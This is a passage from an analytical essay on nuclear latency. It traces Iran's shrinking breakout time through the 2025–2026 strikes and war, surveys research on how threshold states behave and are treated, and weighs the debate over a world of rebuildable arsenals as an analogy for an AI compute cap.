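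The enrichment ceiling also affects how close a given stockpile brings a country to a bomb. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, which was nearly enough for a bomb after further enrichment. The 2015 deal let it keep 300 kilograms, but only at 3.67 percent, which was far too little for a bomb even after further enrichment.

The negotiators could set a low ceiling partly because power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. Some research reactors use fuel enriched to 20 percent, so a higher limit would also have had a civilian justification, but it would have left much less warning time. The essay *AI breakout time* assumes a similar pattern in AI progress.

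### From a year to a week

President Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and his administration reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, and US intelligence still put its breakout time at around 12 months in January 2019. Iran then started to exceed the limits step by step, usually telling the IAEA in advance, and promised to comply again if it got sanctions relief.

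The Arms Control Association and the Congressional Research Service report the following estimates, all of them for one bomb's worth of material:

| Date | Iran's enrichment programme | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | About 200 kg at 20 percent, and more than 10,000 working centrifuges | 2–3 months |
| Under the 2015 deal | Up to 300 kg at 3.67 percent, and 5,060 centrifuges enriching | About 12 months |
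| June 2020 | 1,088 kg at 2 to 4.5 percent, more than 6,100 first-generation centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones | 3–6 months |
| March 2022 | Uranium at up to 60 percent | As little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | A much larger stock at 60 percent | Probably less than 1 week |

Iran's early breaches looked small but had a large effect. In June 2020 it was enriching to only 4.5 percent, less than one percentage point above the deal's ceiling, but its larger stockpile and extra centrifuges had already cut breakout time from a year to six months or less. Enrichment to 60 percent then removed most of the remaining time.

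According to NDTV, Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was 5.5 tonnes by February 2024, about 27 times the deal's limit when both are measured the same way. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the portion enriched to 60 percent grew from 182 kilograms in October 2024 to 275 in February 2025. The IAEA's latest estimate of that portion is 440.9 kilograms.

None of this required a decision to build a bomb. US intelligence believed that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, and still said publicly in 2025 that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that the agency had never had information pointing to a systematic programme to build one. There was some reason for doubt, because US assessments after 2024 dropped that year's statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.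 But if the main judgement was right, Iran was openly hedging, in Levite's sense, when it cut its breakout time from a year to a week and used its enrichment as a bargaining chip.

State Department officials expected that a return to the old limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but to less than 12 months, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Engineers keep that kind of experience even when a treaty requires their state to dismantle the machines.

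### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, and hit the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

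Before the strikes, US intelligence had concluded that Iran could probably enrich the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. After the strikes, the estimate rose to about nine months to a year. That is close to the total time US intelligence had expected under the 2015 deal, but now there were no inspectors at the bombed sites to check the estimate.

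The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government gave preventing an Iranian bomb as one of its reasons for the war. In May, Reuters reporters Slattery, Landay and Banco found that two months of fighting had left the estimate broadly unchanged. The American and Israeli attacks had concentrated on conventional military targets, although Israel had also hit several nuclear sites.

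In June Iran and the United States agreed on a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and that it waived sanctions without ending them permanently. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) reported further American attacks in early November. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026). The American naval blockade continues. On 5 December PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) reported that the war "still has no end in sight".

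Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence how close the country is to a bomb. The IAEA cannot verify where Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent is. Iran's foreign minister said in March that it was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The US director of national intelligence testified that month that Iran had not resumed enrichment. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), in mid-November the agency still did not know the exact location of the plant that inspectors had been about to visit in June 2025, or whether it contained nuclear material.

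### Did the short breakout time bring on the attacks?

In 2020 the Arms Control Association warned that breakout estimates could encourage military action, since they suggest that a state must be stopped before it has enough material for a bomb. Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 seems to fit this warning, as it came a month after the US Defense Intelligence Agency published its breakout estimate of less than a week.

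Over a longer period, the attacks on Iran match its breakout time less closely. American officials put breakout time at about a week in March 2022, but no one bombed the enrichment plants on a large scale for the next three years. When the 2026 war began, Iran was supposedly nine months to a year from a bomb and was not known to be enriching uranium. The United States also had other reasons for that war, including a wish to change Iran's government.

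Iran's short breakout time probably still raised the danger in 2025. A government that suspects a breakout can wait for better evidence if it has a year's warning, but may feel it has to act on suspicion if it has only a week's. Iran also had no great power committed to defending it, unlike Japan, which has held tonnes of separated plutonium for decades under an American security guarantee. We can't tell from Iran's case alone how much each factor contributed.

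The attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program, perhaps by six months according to American estimates, but they also left the IAEA unable to observe the most important sites. The Arms Control Association had also warned that bombing might persuade Iran to seek a nuclear weapon, which it had so far held back from building. There is no public evidence yet that Iran is seeking one.

### Objections to breakout time as a measure

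The one-year figure applied only to plants that Iran had declared, but US officials long thought that Iran was more likely to make its bomb material in secret plants, which a limit on known centrifuges would not affect. Defenders of the deal relied on inspections to address that risk, and IAEA and American officials said they were confident of detecting a breakout by either route. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither the IAEA nor the US government has publicly described any evidence of secret production. These assurances are strong while inspectors have access, but they are much weaker today.

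Another common objection is that enriched uranium is not a bomb. The Crisis Group put confusion between the two first in its list of five misperceptions about breakout time, and the Arms Control Association complained that it makes the threat look more urgent than it is. In 2020, a leaked Israeli assessment gave Iran six months to produce the material but about two years to build a weapon. Counting only the material is still defensible. Producing it is arguably the hardest step, and inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, whereas work on a warhead is easier to hide and harder to measure. A standard based on the finished weapon would give a longer breakout time, but governments would find it harder to tell how much of that time had passed.

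Critics also doubt that any government would break out for a single, untested bomb. Brookings pointed out that most scenarios assume Iran would be reckless enough to risk a military strike for one. Several bombs would need more material, which normally means a longer breakout and a greater chance of getting caught. This objection weakens as the stockpile grows. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* once estimated that Iran might be able to enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week and for eight in less than two weeks, though it would then have to turn the uranium into weapon components.

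The estimates are also inexact, because analysts have to assume how efficient the centrifuges are, how many will break, and how quickly Iran could rearrange them. The IAEA had more than a decade of data on the first-generation centrifuges but far less on the advanced ones, and the range of three to six months in June 2020 reflects that uncertainty. Limiting Iran to the older centrifuges lengthened the breakout time and made the estimate of it easier to trust.

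Breakout time measures capacity but not intent, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Iran's breakout time fell by more than 98 percent without any known decision to build a bomb, so someone watching only that number would have thought a weapon was much closer than US intelligence did. But intentions are hard to observe and can change suddenly, while installing thousands of centrifuges takes time. The officials who used the measure did not treat it as a forecast. A State Department official called it "a useful metric to help quantify" American negotiating goals, and admitted that it had also helped sell the deal politically.

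The Arms Control Association wants governments to combine technical limits with sanctions relief, investment and regional security talks intended to change what Iran's leaders want. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, testified in 2012 that Iran weighed benefits against drawbacks in its nuclear decisions, which gave other countries opportunities to influence it. Such efforts are slow, so a one-week breakout time leaves little chance for them to work once a crisis has started.

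## What threshold states have done, and what has been done to them

Few threshold states have fared as badly as Iran, and most have neither built a bomb nor come under attack. There have been only about 30 threshold states since 1939, and the main statistical studies disagree about whether latency makes a state safer.

### How many latent states built the bomb

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that a US president in the 1970s might have to face a world of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. There are nine today. The capacity to make bomb material spread about as widely as Kennedy feared the bomb would. At the peak in 1987, 22 countries were running plants to make it, but more than half of them had no nuclear weapons.

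Of the 31 states in Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset, 10 built nuclear weapons. Whitlark and Mehta list 32 states, of which 10 built weapons, 17 others had a weapons programme at some point, and only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had one. By elimination, Japan must be among the 17, presumably because of its research during the Second World War. These counts depend a good deal on what the researcher treats as a weapons programme.

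One in three is a poor estimate of the risk that a civil programme will turn into a military one. The United States, the Soviet Union and most of the other states that acquired nuclear weapons built their first plants to make bombs, so for them latency was only a stage on the way to a weapon. India comes closer to the path people worry about. It already had a civil nuclear programme when Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri reluctantly accepted work on nuclear explosives, after a 1962 border war with China and China's first nuclear test two years later.

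A yearly rate is more useful for judging how long a group of latent states will probably stay unarmed. Since the mid-1970s, roughly a dozen states without nuclear weapons have had plants running at any one time, and three such states (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) later built a bomb. That is three in about 600 state-years, or half a percent per state per year. This rough estimate probably overstates the risk from purely civil programmes, since all three states were seeking weapons or seriously considering them by the time their plants were working.

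### How North Korea left the treaty

North Korea is the only state that has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. It joined in 1985 but did not let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and they asked to see two sites where they suspected it was hiding the waste. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

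North Korea's closeness to a bomb may have protected it for a while. In the early 1990s the CIA thought there was an even chance that it already had one or two weapons. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann 2025) suggests that this uncertainty may have influenced some American officials considering military action in 1994. That October North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze left the reprocessing plant standing and about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage under inspection.

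The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty with immediate effect, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It then reprocessed the stored fuel, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb.

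Other governments got almost no formal notice, but they had known about the problem for ten years. They had no response they were willing to use, since bombing the reactor could have started a war, and Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. The case is weak evidence about civil programmes, because North Korea had probably wanted weapons all along. It is better evidence that a state can resume more or less where it left off if it keeps its equipment and material intact during a freeze.

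### Whether latency deters attacks

A latent state cannot retaliate with a nuclear weapon immediately, but an attacker has to consider that it might build one later. Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether this makes a difference by estimating the chance that one country would start a militarised dispute with another in each year from 1945 to 2000. Such a dispute can be anything from a threat of force to an attack. They included every pair of countries and counted each direction separately, so India's conduct towards Pakistan was one case and Pakistan's towards India was another.

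Fuhrmann and Tkach found that countries were nearly 40 percent less likely to start a dispute with a state that had nuclear latency than with a similar state without it. This result held when they controlled for active weapons programmes. Latent states were also 77 percent more likely to start disputes themselves, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once weapons programmes were controlled for.

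Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, which they summarize as "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". Using a different research design and counting only violent disputes, they found no significant link between latency and being the target of a dispute. Latent states were also no better at forcing concessions from others. They started more disputes, and the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them.

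Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what each pair of researchers counted. Latency could discourage threats and shows of force while doing little to stop a government that has already decided to fight. That would be odd, though, because a threat to build nuclear weapons ought to be most believable when the danger is greatest, so the effect should be stronger in violent disputes than in minor ones.

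*When personalism matters* (2024) used much of the same data and agreed with Fuhrmann and Tkach on deterrence, finding that latent states were less likely to become targets. This held in a stricter test that controlled for any fixed characteristics of each pair of countries. The paper also agreed with Mehta and Whitlark on aggression, finding that latent states were about 40 percent more likely to start disputes, but the effect was concentrated in dictatorships where one leader rules with few constraints. These regimes were also nearly twice as likely as others to pursue latency.

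The percentages sound large because the underlying risks are small. For an average pair of countries, the yearly chance that one starts a dispute with the other is about 0.015 percent if the first is not latent and 0.021 percent if it is. All three studies also draw on only a few dozen latent states, even though their models include thousands of pairs. The two studies that share a dataset do not independently confirm each other. Fuhrmann and Tkach, whose measure ignores plant size, called their evidence preliminary and did not claim to have shown that latency caused the difference.

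### When latency gives a state influence

Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, no longer asks simply whether latency deters but tries to establish when it does. The theory distinguishes three ways in which a state could use the weapons it has not built:

- **Deterrence by proliferation.** The state threatens to build a bomb if others treat it badly. In 1973 Spain showed US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study indicating that it could build a weapon quickly, which implied that it might do so unless Washington gave it more protection.
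- **Deterrence by delayed attack.** The state threatens to build a bomb after an attack and use it in revenge. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president of Iran, said in 2005 that attacking Iran would be "foolhardy" once it had mastered the fuel cycle.
- **Deterrence by doubt.** The state is so close to a bomb that its rivals can't be sure it doesn't have one, as with North Korea in the early 1990s.

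Delay weakens all of these threats, because an attacker may expect to win, or to destroy the nuclear plants, before the bomb is ready. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of his book, Fuhrmann (2024) adds that building a bomb is costly for the state making the threat and that the threat may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent.

Fuhrmann therefore expects latency to work only if rivals know that the state has an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Such a plant considerably shortens the time needed to build a bomb, since countries have taken about ten years on average to produce significant amounts of bomb material, and only seven of the 18 that tried to develop centrifuges succeeded. The stakes must also be high. Nobody would have believed, for example, that Japan was about to build a bomb because Russian military planes had briefly entered its airspace in 2006.

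The third condition is restraint, which is essential for deterrence by proliferation and lowers the risks of the other two approaches. A state can hardly use the threat of a bomb to win better treatment if everyone thinks it will build one anyway. Fuhrmann calls a programme unrestrained if the country's leaders have firmly decided to build a bomb, have made it a national priority with broad support at home, and have no intention of turning back. A state still counts as restrained if its politicians show some interest in a bomb, as Japan's have.

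*Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024) tests the theory statistically by looking at what changed when states became latent, and adds 20 case studies. States that had a plant and showed restraint faced fewer international crises, and their rivals' foreign policies moved closer to their own. The US allies among them received more American troops. Unrestrained programmes deterred less reliably and risked preventive attack and arms racing. Laboratory-scale work helped much less than larger plants. The theory predicts only small and inconsistent benefits, well below those of an actual arsenal.

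The condition of restraint makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. Researchers can often judge from archives whether leaders had decided to build a bomb, but rivals had to guess at the time, and they acted on their guesses. Restraint evidently protects a state only if its enemies believe in it. Fuhrmann wrote in April 2025 that Iran had the right technology but that some American and Israeli officials thought it was bent on a weapon, which made an attack more likely. Israel attacked two months later, while US intelligence was still saying that Iran was not building a bomb.

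It is also hard to explain why something didn't happen. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, publicly warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if it was attacked. No attack followed, but no one can show that the warning helped prevent one.

### Whether a state can be too close to a bomb

Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argued that states using the prospect of a bomb to win concessions from Washington have a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. Volpe's book *Leveraging Latency* (2023) develops the argument. A bargaining state has to convince others both that it will build a bomb if it doesn't get what it wants and that it won't if it does. A state with hardly any nuclear technology can't make the threat credible. One that can already produce the material and turn it into a weapon struggles to make the promise credible, because others assume it will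 build a bomb whatever they offer.

Fuhrmann disagrees about the upper end, arguing that being technically closer to a bomb improves deterrence. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Volpe writes mostly about winning concessions and Fuhrmann about preventing attacks. A state that wants to avoid attack may not mind some suspicion, but one that wants reactors, aid or a security guarantee needs the other side to trust it to keep the bargain. Fuhrmann also agrees with Volpe that a latent state has to reassure others.

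If Volpe is right, that might also explain why Mehta and Whitlark found no bargaining advantage, since gains for states in the middle could cancel out losses for those closest to a bomb when all latent states are averaged. But the right amount of latency is hard to identify before bargaining starts. There have been few such negotiations, and it would be easy to decide afterwards that the states that did well must have had the right amount. The argument also depends on a powerful opponent who badly wants to prevent a bomb. Fuhrmann notes that Donald Trump has endorsed Japan getting its own nuclear weapons. If that became American policy, threatening to build them would no longer give Japan leverage over the United States.

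### Attacks and sanctions

Governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes much more often than they have done it. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps (2010) compiled a database of cases in which a country seriously considered a preventive attack on an adversary's nuclear plants. They counted 18 between 1942 and 2000. There may have been more, since some governments' private discussions may not have come to light. The period also excludes Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 and the later attacks on Iran.

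Prime Minister Menachem Begin justified Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq by arguing that Israel would otherwise have had to sit by while Saddam Hussein built several bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. In both Iraq and Syria, Israel had a single important target, a reactor that was not yet running. Fuhrmann thinks this is typical. Bombing a working plant can spread radioactive material, and by the time a state can enrich or reprocess on any scale, it usually has many sites, some of them buried or secret. Brazil, for instance, has nine sensitive fuel-cycle facilities and six reactors spread over four states. Centrifuges are also easy to move. Libya moved some in 2002 because it feared an attack, and an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge parts in a garden before the 1991 Gulf War.

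If that is right, a state is in most danger while it is developing latency and becomes safer once it has it. The attacks on Iran in 2025 are a serious exception. They hit working enrichment plants, one of them deep under a mountain, so a mature programme protects a state less than Fuhrmann supposed. The aftermath supports the rest of the argument better, since inspectors have not been able to account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

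Sanctions are a more common response, but how others react to latency depends partly on how a state acquires it. *Atomic Ambiguity*, by Whitlark, Mehta and Eleonora Mattiacci, used data on diplomatic events and found that the United States made more friendly overtures to latent states whose plants were in the open, and fewer to states that tried to hide theirs. Washington may have been rewarding openness, or trying to win these states over before they chose a bomb. It may also simply have been friendlier with the kind of state that has nothing to hide.

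According to Fuhrmann and Tkach, 21 of the 31 latent states built at least one plant covertly, and all 21 arguably had weapons programmes. So when researchers find that latency attracts sanctions or threats, part of the effect is probably a reaction to hidden weapons programmes.

### Whether one state's capability prompts its neighbours

The domino theory of proliferation holds that when one state gets the bomb, its rivals feel they have to follow. Some strategists have extended the idea to latency. US intelligence warned in 1981 that the emergence of latent states "could initiate a process of destabilizing counter-actions", such as attacks on their plants or new weapons programmes in neighbouring states.

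Chains of this kind have occurred among states that built weapons. Stalin pushed for a Soviet bomb after the United States used two against Japan. India's nuclear explosives project followed China's first test, and Pakistan became more determined to arm once it thought India had brought nuclear weapons to the region. More recently, after the 2015 deal let Iran keep some enrichment, Saudi Arabia began to talk about acquiring its own, which Whitlark and Mehta see as an attempt to counterbalance Iran.

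But far fewer countries have followed others in seeking nuclear weapons than people predicted. In 1958 the CIA expected "strong pressures in Belgium" to build nuclear weapons if France and West Germany did. France tested a bomb in 1960, West Germany never built one, and Belgium ran a pilot reprocessing plant for eight years without going further. Another CIA assessment that year named France, Canada and Sweden as the non-nuclear countries that could have a bomb within five years, and only France built one. In 1982, during the Falklands War, a White House memo warned that a humiliating defeat for Argentina would leave both Argentina and Brazil seeking nuclear arsenals. Argentina lost, and within a decade the two countries were inspecting each other's nuclear plants.

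Fuhrmann's evidence suggests that latency can slow an arms race. A state may hold back from building a bomb if it knows that its neighbour could quickly follow. Fuhrmann finds that rivals of a latent state with a restrained programme were less likely to arm, while unrestrained programmes encouraged arms races. This deterrence does not always work. According to Fuhrmann, North Korea probably expected its 2006 nuclear test to strengthen South Korean interest in a bomb, but went ahead because it was more worried about the United States.

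Whitlark and Mehta wrote in 2019 that nobody had properly studied whether latency itself spreads from neighbour to neighbour. The number of countries with enrichment plants gives a rough answer. It has stayed fairly level since the early 1970s, when it should have climbed steadily if each new plant had prompted even one rival to build another. Part of the reason is that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, worked hard to keep the technology from spreading, and Washington pressed allies such as South Korea to give up their plans. The steady total therefore shows that governments can prevent this spread with effort, but it is little guide to what would happen if they stopped trying.

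RSIS expects the number of latent states to rise as more countries adopt nuclear power and look for alternatives to Russian enrichment. The increase may therefore have more to do with demand for fuel than with rivalry between states. Many of the small reactors now under development will need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, and countries that hold stocks of this fuel would have shorter breakout times.

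### Why latent states have mostly held back

The states that became latent and stayed that way may have had other reasons to behave well, so their record may make latency look safer than it is. The 31 are a varied group that includes democracies and dictatorships, rich and poor countries, and both friends and enemies of the United States. Those that still run large plants without wanting a bomb are less varied. RSIS lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, all of which accept IAEA inspection. Three of the five also have a treaty under which the United States would defend them.

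Some of the sorting comes from how researchers count. Fuhrmann and Tkach stop treating a state as latent in the year it assembles its first weapons, so the most dangerous states leave the group and those that remain look more restrained over time. A study of how latent states behave after several decades therefore mostly covers states that chose not to build weapons.

The threat of sanctions also deters some states from ever starting a weapons programme, so they don't appear in the record of sanctions imposed. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) examined a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, along with the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes. It concluded that since the late 1970s only isolated, inward-looking regimes have pursued nuclear weapons and been sanctioned by the United States for it. Those regimes are the hardest to influence, so sanctions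 usually appear to fail. States with more to lose had already decided against trying, partly because of the threat of sanctions, whether or not they were latent.

The five states that built nuclear weapons after the first five nuclear powers fit well with the explanation that alliances and inspections are the main reason latent states stay unarmed. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs, and North Korea left. None of the five had a protector it trusted as much as Japan and West Germany trusted the United States.

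Selection probably doesn't explain everything. *When personalism matters* finds that latent states face fewer disputes even after controlling for how closely each country's alliances matched those of the United States, a crude proxy for American protection. Argentina and Brazil had no guarantee comparable to Japan's and still stopped short of building weapons. Inspection has been less common than the best-known cases suggest. Few plants were under safeguards before 1990, and only about half were by the end of 2012, though the total includes plants in countries that already had nuclear weapons.

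### What the record says about many threshold states at once

Almost none of this research tests whether the number of latent states matters. Studies usually compare individual states, or pairs of states, to find out whether latency changes how they behave. In principle, the dataset could show whether years with more latent states were more dangerous, but the number has changed so little since the 1970s that there is little to compare. Fuhrmann says historical evidence can hardly settle the extreme case, in which every nuclear power has dismantled its weapons but could rebuild them.

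Whitlark and Mehta worry about the rising number of latent states, but they argue from how bargaining works and do not measure the effect. More latent allies could demand more from the United States in return for not building a bomb. More latent rivals would mean more chances for one government to mistake another's fuel programme for a weapons programme, especially in regions already at war.

The historical rate of half a percent per state per year is another reason for concern. If states decided independently, the chance of at least one building a bomb within 20 years would be about 18 percent with two latent states and about 63 percent with ten. The studies contain no evidence that the rate falls as the number of latent states grows.

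Roughly a dozen latent states have coexisted for about fifty years without setting off a general rush to build nuclear weapons. This is evidence that a fair number of threshold states can coexist, at least while great powers protect some, inspectors visit most, and governments punish those that go too far. The states were also scattered across the world, and few had a latent rival next door. Argentina and Brazil did, and they ended up inspecting each other. India and Pakistan were in a similar position for part of the 1980s, and both now have nuclear arsenals.

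## Whether a world of many threshold states would be stable in a crisis

Latent states have always existed alongside countries with nuclear weapons. Under a compute cap, no party could lawfully have the forbidden system, but many could build it. The closest nuclear counterpart is a hypothetical world in which every nuclear power has dismantled its weapons but could rebuild them. Strategists have argued for decades about whether such a world would remain stable in a serious crisis.

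### Weaponless deterrence and virtual arsenals

*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea that potential weapons could deter real ones to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put nuclear plants under an international authority. The authority could not have defended a plant against the country it stood in, so the planners wanted to spread the plants among the main powers, so that if one government seized its plants, the others could seize theirs and nobody would gain an advantage. On this reasoning, an agreement becomes safer when more countries have the dangerous equipment, which contradicts the worry that letting late entrants rise to a compute cap would make an agreement less safe.

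The journalist Jonathan Schell made the best-known case that such a world would be stable in his book *The Abolition* (1984). Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without first creating a world government to enforce the ban. He argued that because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, any state that broke the ban would soon face rivals who had rearmed too. The state would foresee that it would gain only a short lead before the old balance of terror returned, so it would not start. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory." His agreement would let states stay ready to rearm, up to a defined level. He also wanted them to have missile defences, because a large, well-tested defence could probably stop the small, untested force that a cheat might build in secret.

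In *The Abolition*, Schell measured safety by how much time separated the world from nuclear destruction. McFarlane (1984), in a review also titled *The Abolition*, explains that taking warheads off missiles would add the time needed to put them back, and dismantling the warheads would add months or years. McFarlane liked this idea but doubted that shame before world opinion would stop a superpower from cheating. The New York Review of Books complained that Schell did not explain who would preserve the stalemate or how.

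Schell's later writing is not entirely consistent about enforcement. In *Reaching Zero* (The Nation, 2010), he thought the conventional forces of the other countries would "surely suffice" against a violator. But in *The Power of Abolition*, he had accepted that if Russia broke the agreement, nobody could stop it except by returning to nuclear weapons. Both statements can be true only if the first is about weaker states.

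In 1997 the defence analyst Michael Mazarr edited a book of essays on "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which states would keep missiles, guidance systems, warheads and fissile material but store them apart. They could assemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks, much faster than in Schell's scheme. A 1993 RAND study had proposed that the major powers keep a few working weapons and the ability to rebuild hundreds more within months. The United States already follows a mild version of this policy. Ford, who worked on it as a government official, says that spare warheads and production capacity have allowed the country to deploy fewer weapons since the Cold War. In all these schemes, states hedge openly and by agreement.

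### Schelling's race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought supporters of abolition had neglected the most important case, a major war breaking out in a world without nuclear weapons (Schelling, 2009, *A world without nuclear weapons?*). No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, and within six years one of the countries at war had invented, built and used them. Countries fighting a major war after abolition would not need to invent them again.

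Schelling reasoned that a responsible government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a kitchen freezer, so it would have to assume that others had hidden some. When war seemed likely, it would expect its enemies to start rearming and would start too. The first to finish could bomb its enemy's weapons plants, demand that the enemy let in inspectors and give up its programme, or attack the enemy's leadership and demand surrender. Each government would believe it was acting in self-defence. Schelling concluded that "it would be a nervous world", and expected every former nuclear power to keep plans for rapid rearmament and lists of foreign plants to strike.

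Other strategists had already made parts of this argument. Herman Kahn warned in 1960 that the side ahead in a rearmament race might feel obliged to end the race by attacking its opponent. Critics often compare the situation to 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on striking before Russia had finished mobilising, so Russia's mobilisation helped bring on the war. Kenneth Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons generally kept the peace, replied to Schell that only the weapons themselves can deter, not the factories that make them.

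Schelling cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited* (2008) as one of the few works that openly questioned the goal of zero nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Disarmament*, a collection of essays, also refers to Glaser on why supporters of deterrence worry about shrinking arsenals. Kahn had given one reason why small numbers could be dangerous, which is that a small violation matters more when the agreed limit is lower. A dozen hidden bombs would make little difference against a rival with a thousand but could be decisive against a rival with none.

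### Where the two sides disagree

Schell's argument works best if rivals can rearm at about the same speed. Mazarr called unequal speed perhaps the most serious problem with virtual arsenals. According to one paper that Ford cites, Russia can probably make far more plutonium cores a year than the United States, because it regularly remanufactures its warheads while the United States maintains old ones. Legislatures and safety rules might also slow a democracy down. To agree on equal speeds, states would have to compare secret warhead designs and military procedures. Ford expects them to compete over speed instead, by choosing designs that are quick to assemble and making parts in advance.

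Rivals also have to notice the rearmament in time. Material may be hidden, and a state that wants to stay ready has to practise, so its drills can look like rearmament, especially in a crisis. Governments may also prefer to overlook a violation. David Kay, a former weapons inspector who contributed to Mazarr's book, gave the example of Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars. He expected the temptation to ignore violations to be stronger if admitting one meant restarting a nuclear arms race.

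Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, argued that Schelling's case depends in large part on the supposedly irresistible appeal of nuclear weapons in a major crisis. If finishing first brings little advantage, states have little reason to race. Mazarr thought a race would be fairly safe because states were unlikely to plan on firing weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Ford finds this too trusting, since plans can change when a country is losing a war. The historical record partly supports Mazarr. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it neither attacked the Soviet weapons programme nor forced Stalin to give it up. Schelling himself counts about eight later wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, though none was between great powers racing to rearm.

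Finally, the means of rebuilding have to survive an attack. Schell considered this essential, and the physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, whom Ford quotes, think deep tunnels would provide enough protection. Ford is doubtful because rebuilding a nuclear force takes many steps. A warhead has to leave storage, reach a missile, go aboard a submarine and get out of port, and an attacker needs to block only one of those steps. Good inspection makes this worse because it gives every party a list of the others' important sites. Mazarr admitted that verification and survival conflict, and that there might be no way to resolve the conflict.

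### A two-state rearmament game

A small game with invented numbers shows how much the outcome of a crisis depends on the value of being first. Two states that can rearm equally fast must each decide whether to rearm or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each scores 0. A state that rearms loses 6 points for the expense, the sanctions and the risk of accidents. If it rearms alone, it also gains *F*, the value of being first, and the other state loses 2*F*, because losing hurts more than winning helps. If both rearm, they finish together and deter each other, so each loses only the 6 points.

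| Value of being first (*F*) | Score for rearming alone | Score for being left behind | Score if both rearm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −4 | −6 | Both hold back |
| 4 | −2 | −8 | −6 | Depends on what each expects |
| 8 | +2 | −16 | −6 | Both rearm |

When *F* is 2, holding back is better whatever the other state does. When *F* is 8, rearming is always better, even though both states end up worse off than if they had held back. This is Schelling's race, which game theorists would call a prisoner's dilemma. Once *F* is above 3, a state that expects its rival to rearm should rearm too, because −6 is better than −2*F*. Above 6, it should rearm even if it expects its rival to hold back.

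When *F* is between 3 and 6, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. With *F* at 4, neither state wants to rearm alone, but each would rather join a race than be left behind. If a state thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to rearm, it does better by rearming. So two governments that both want peace could start a race because each fears the other will rearm.

Schell would object that real states can watch each other and respond. Suppose the rival has a probability *r* of noticing the rearmament and catching up in time to cancel the lead. The state that starts rearming can then expect a score of (1 − *r*)*F* − 6, which is positive only if *r* is below 1 − 6/*F*. When *F* is 8, a chance of just over 25 percent that the rival catches up makes the expected score negative. When *F* is 60, ten times the deduction for rearming, the chance has to be above 90 percent.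 Schell's deterrence can work even for a valuable prize if detection and response are good, but they have to be closer to perfect as the prize becomes more decisive.

If *F* is 4 and one state is so much slower that it will lose any race, it gets −14 from racing and −8 from holding back. It therefore has no reason to join an open race, but it has reason to start early in secret or to bomb the faster state's plants.

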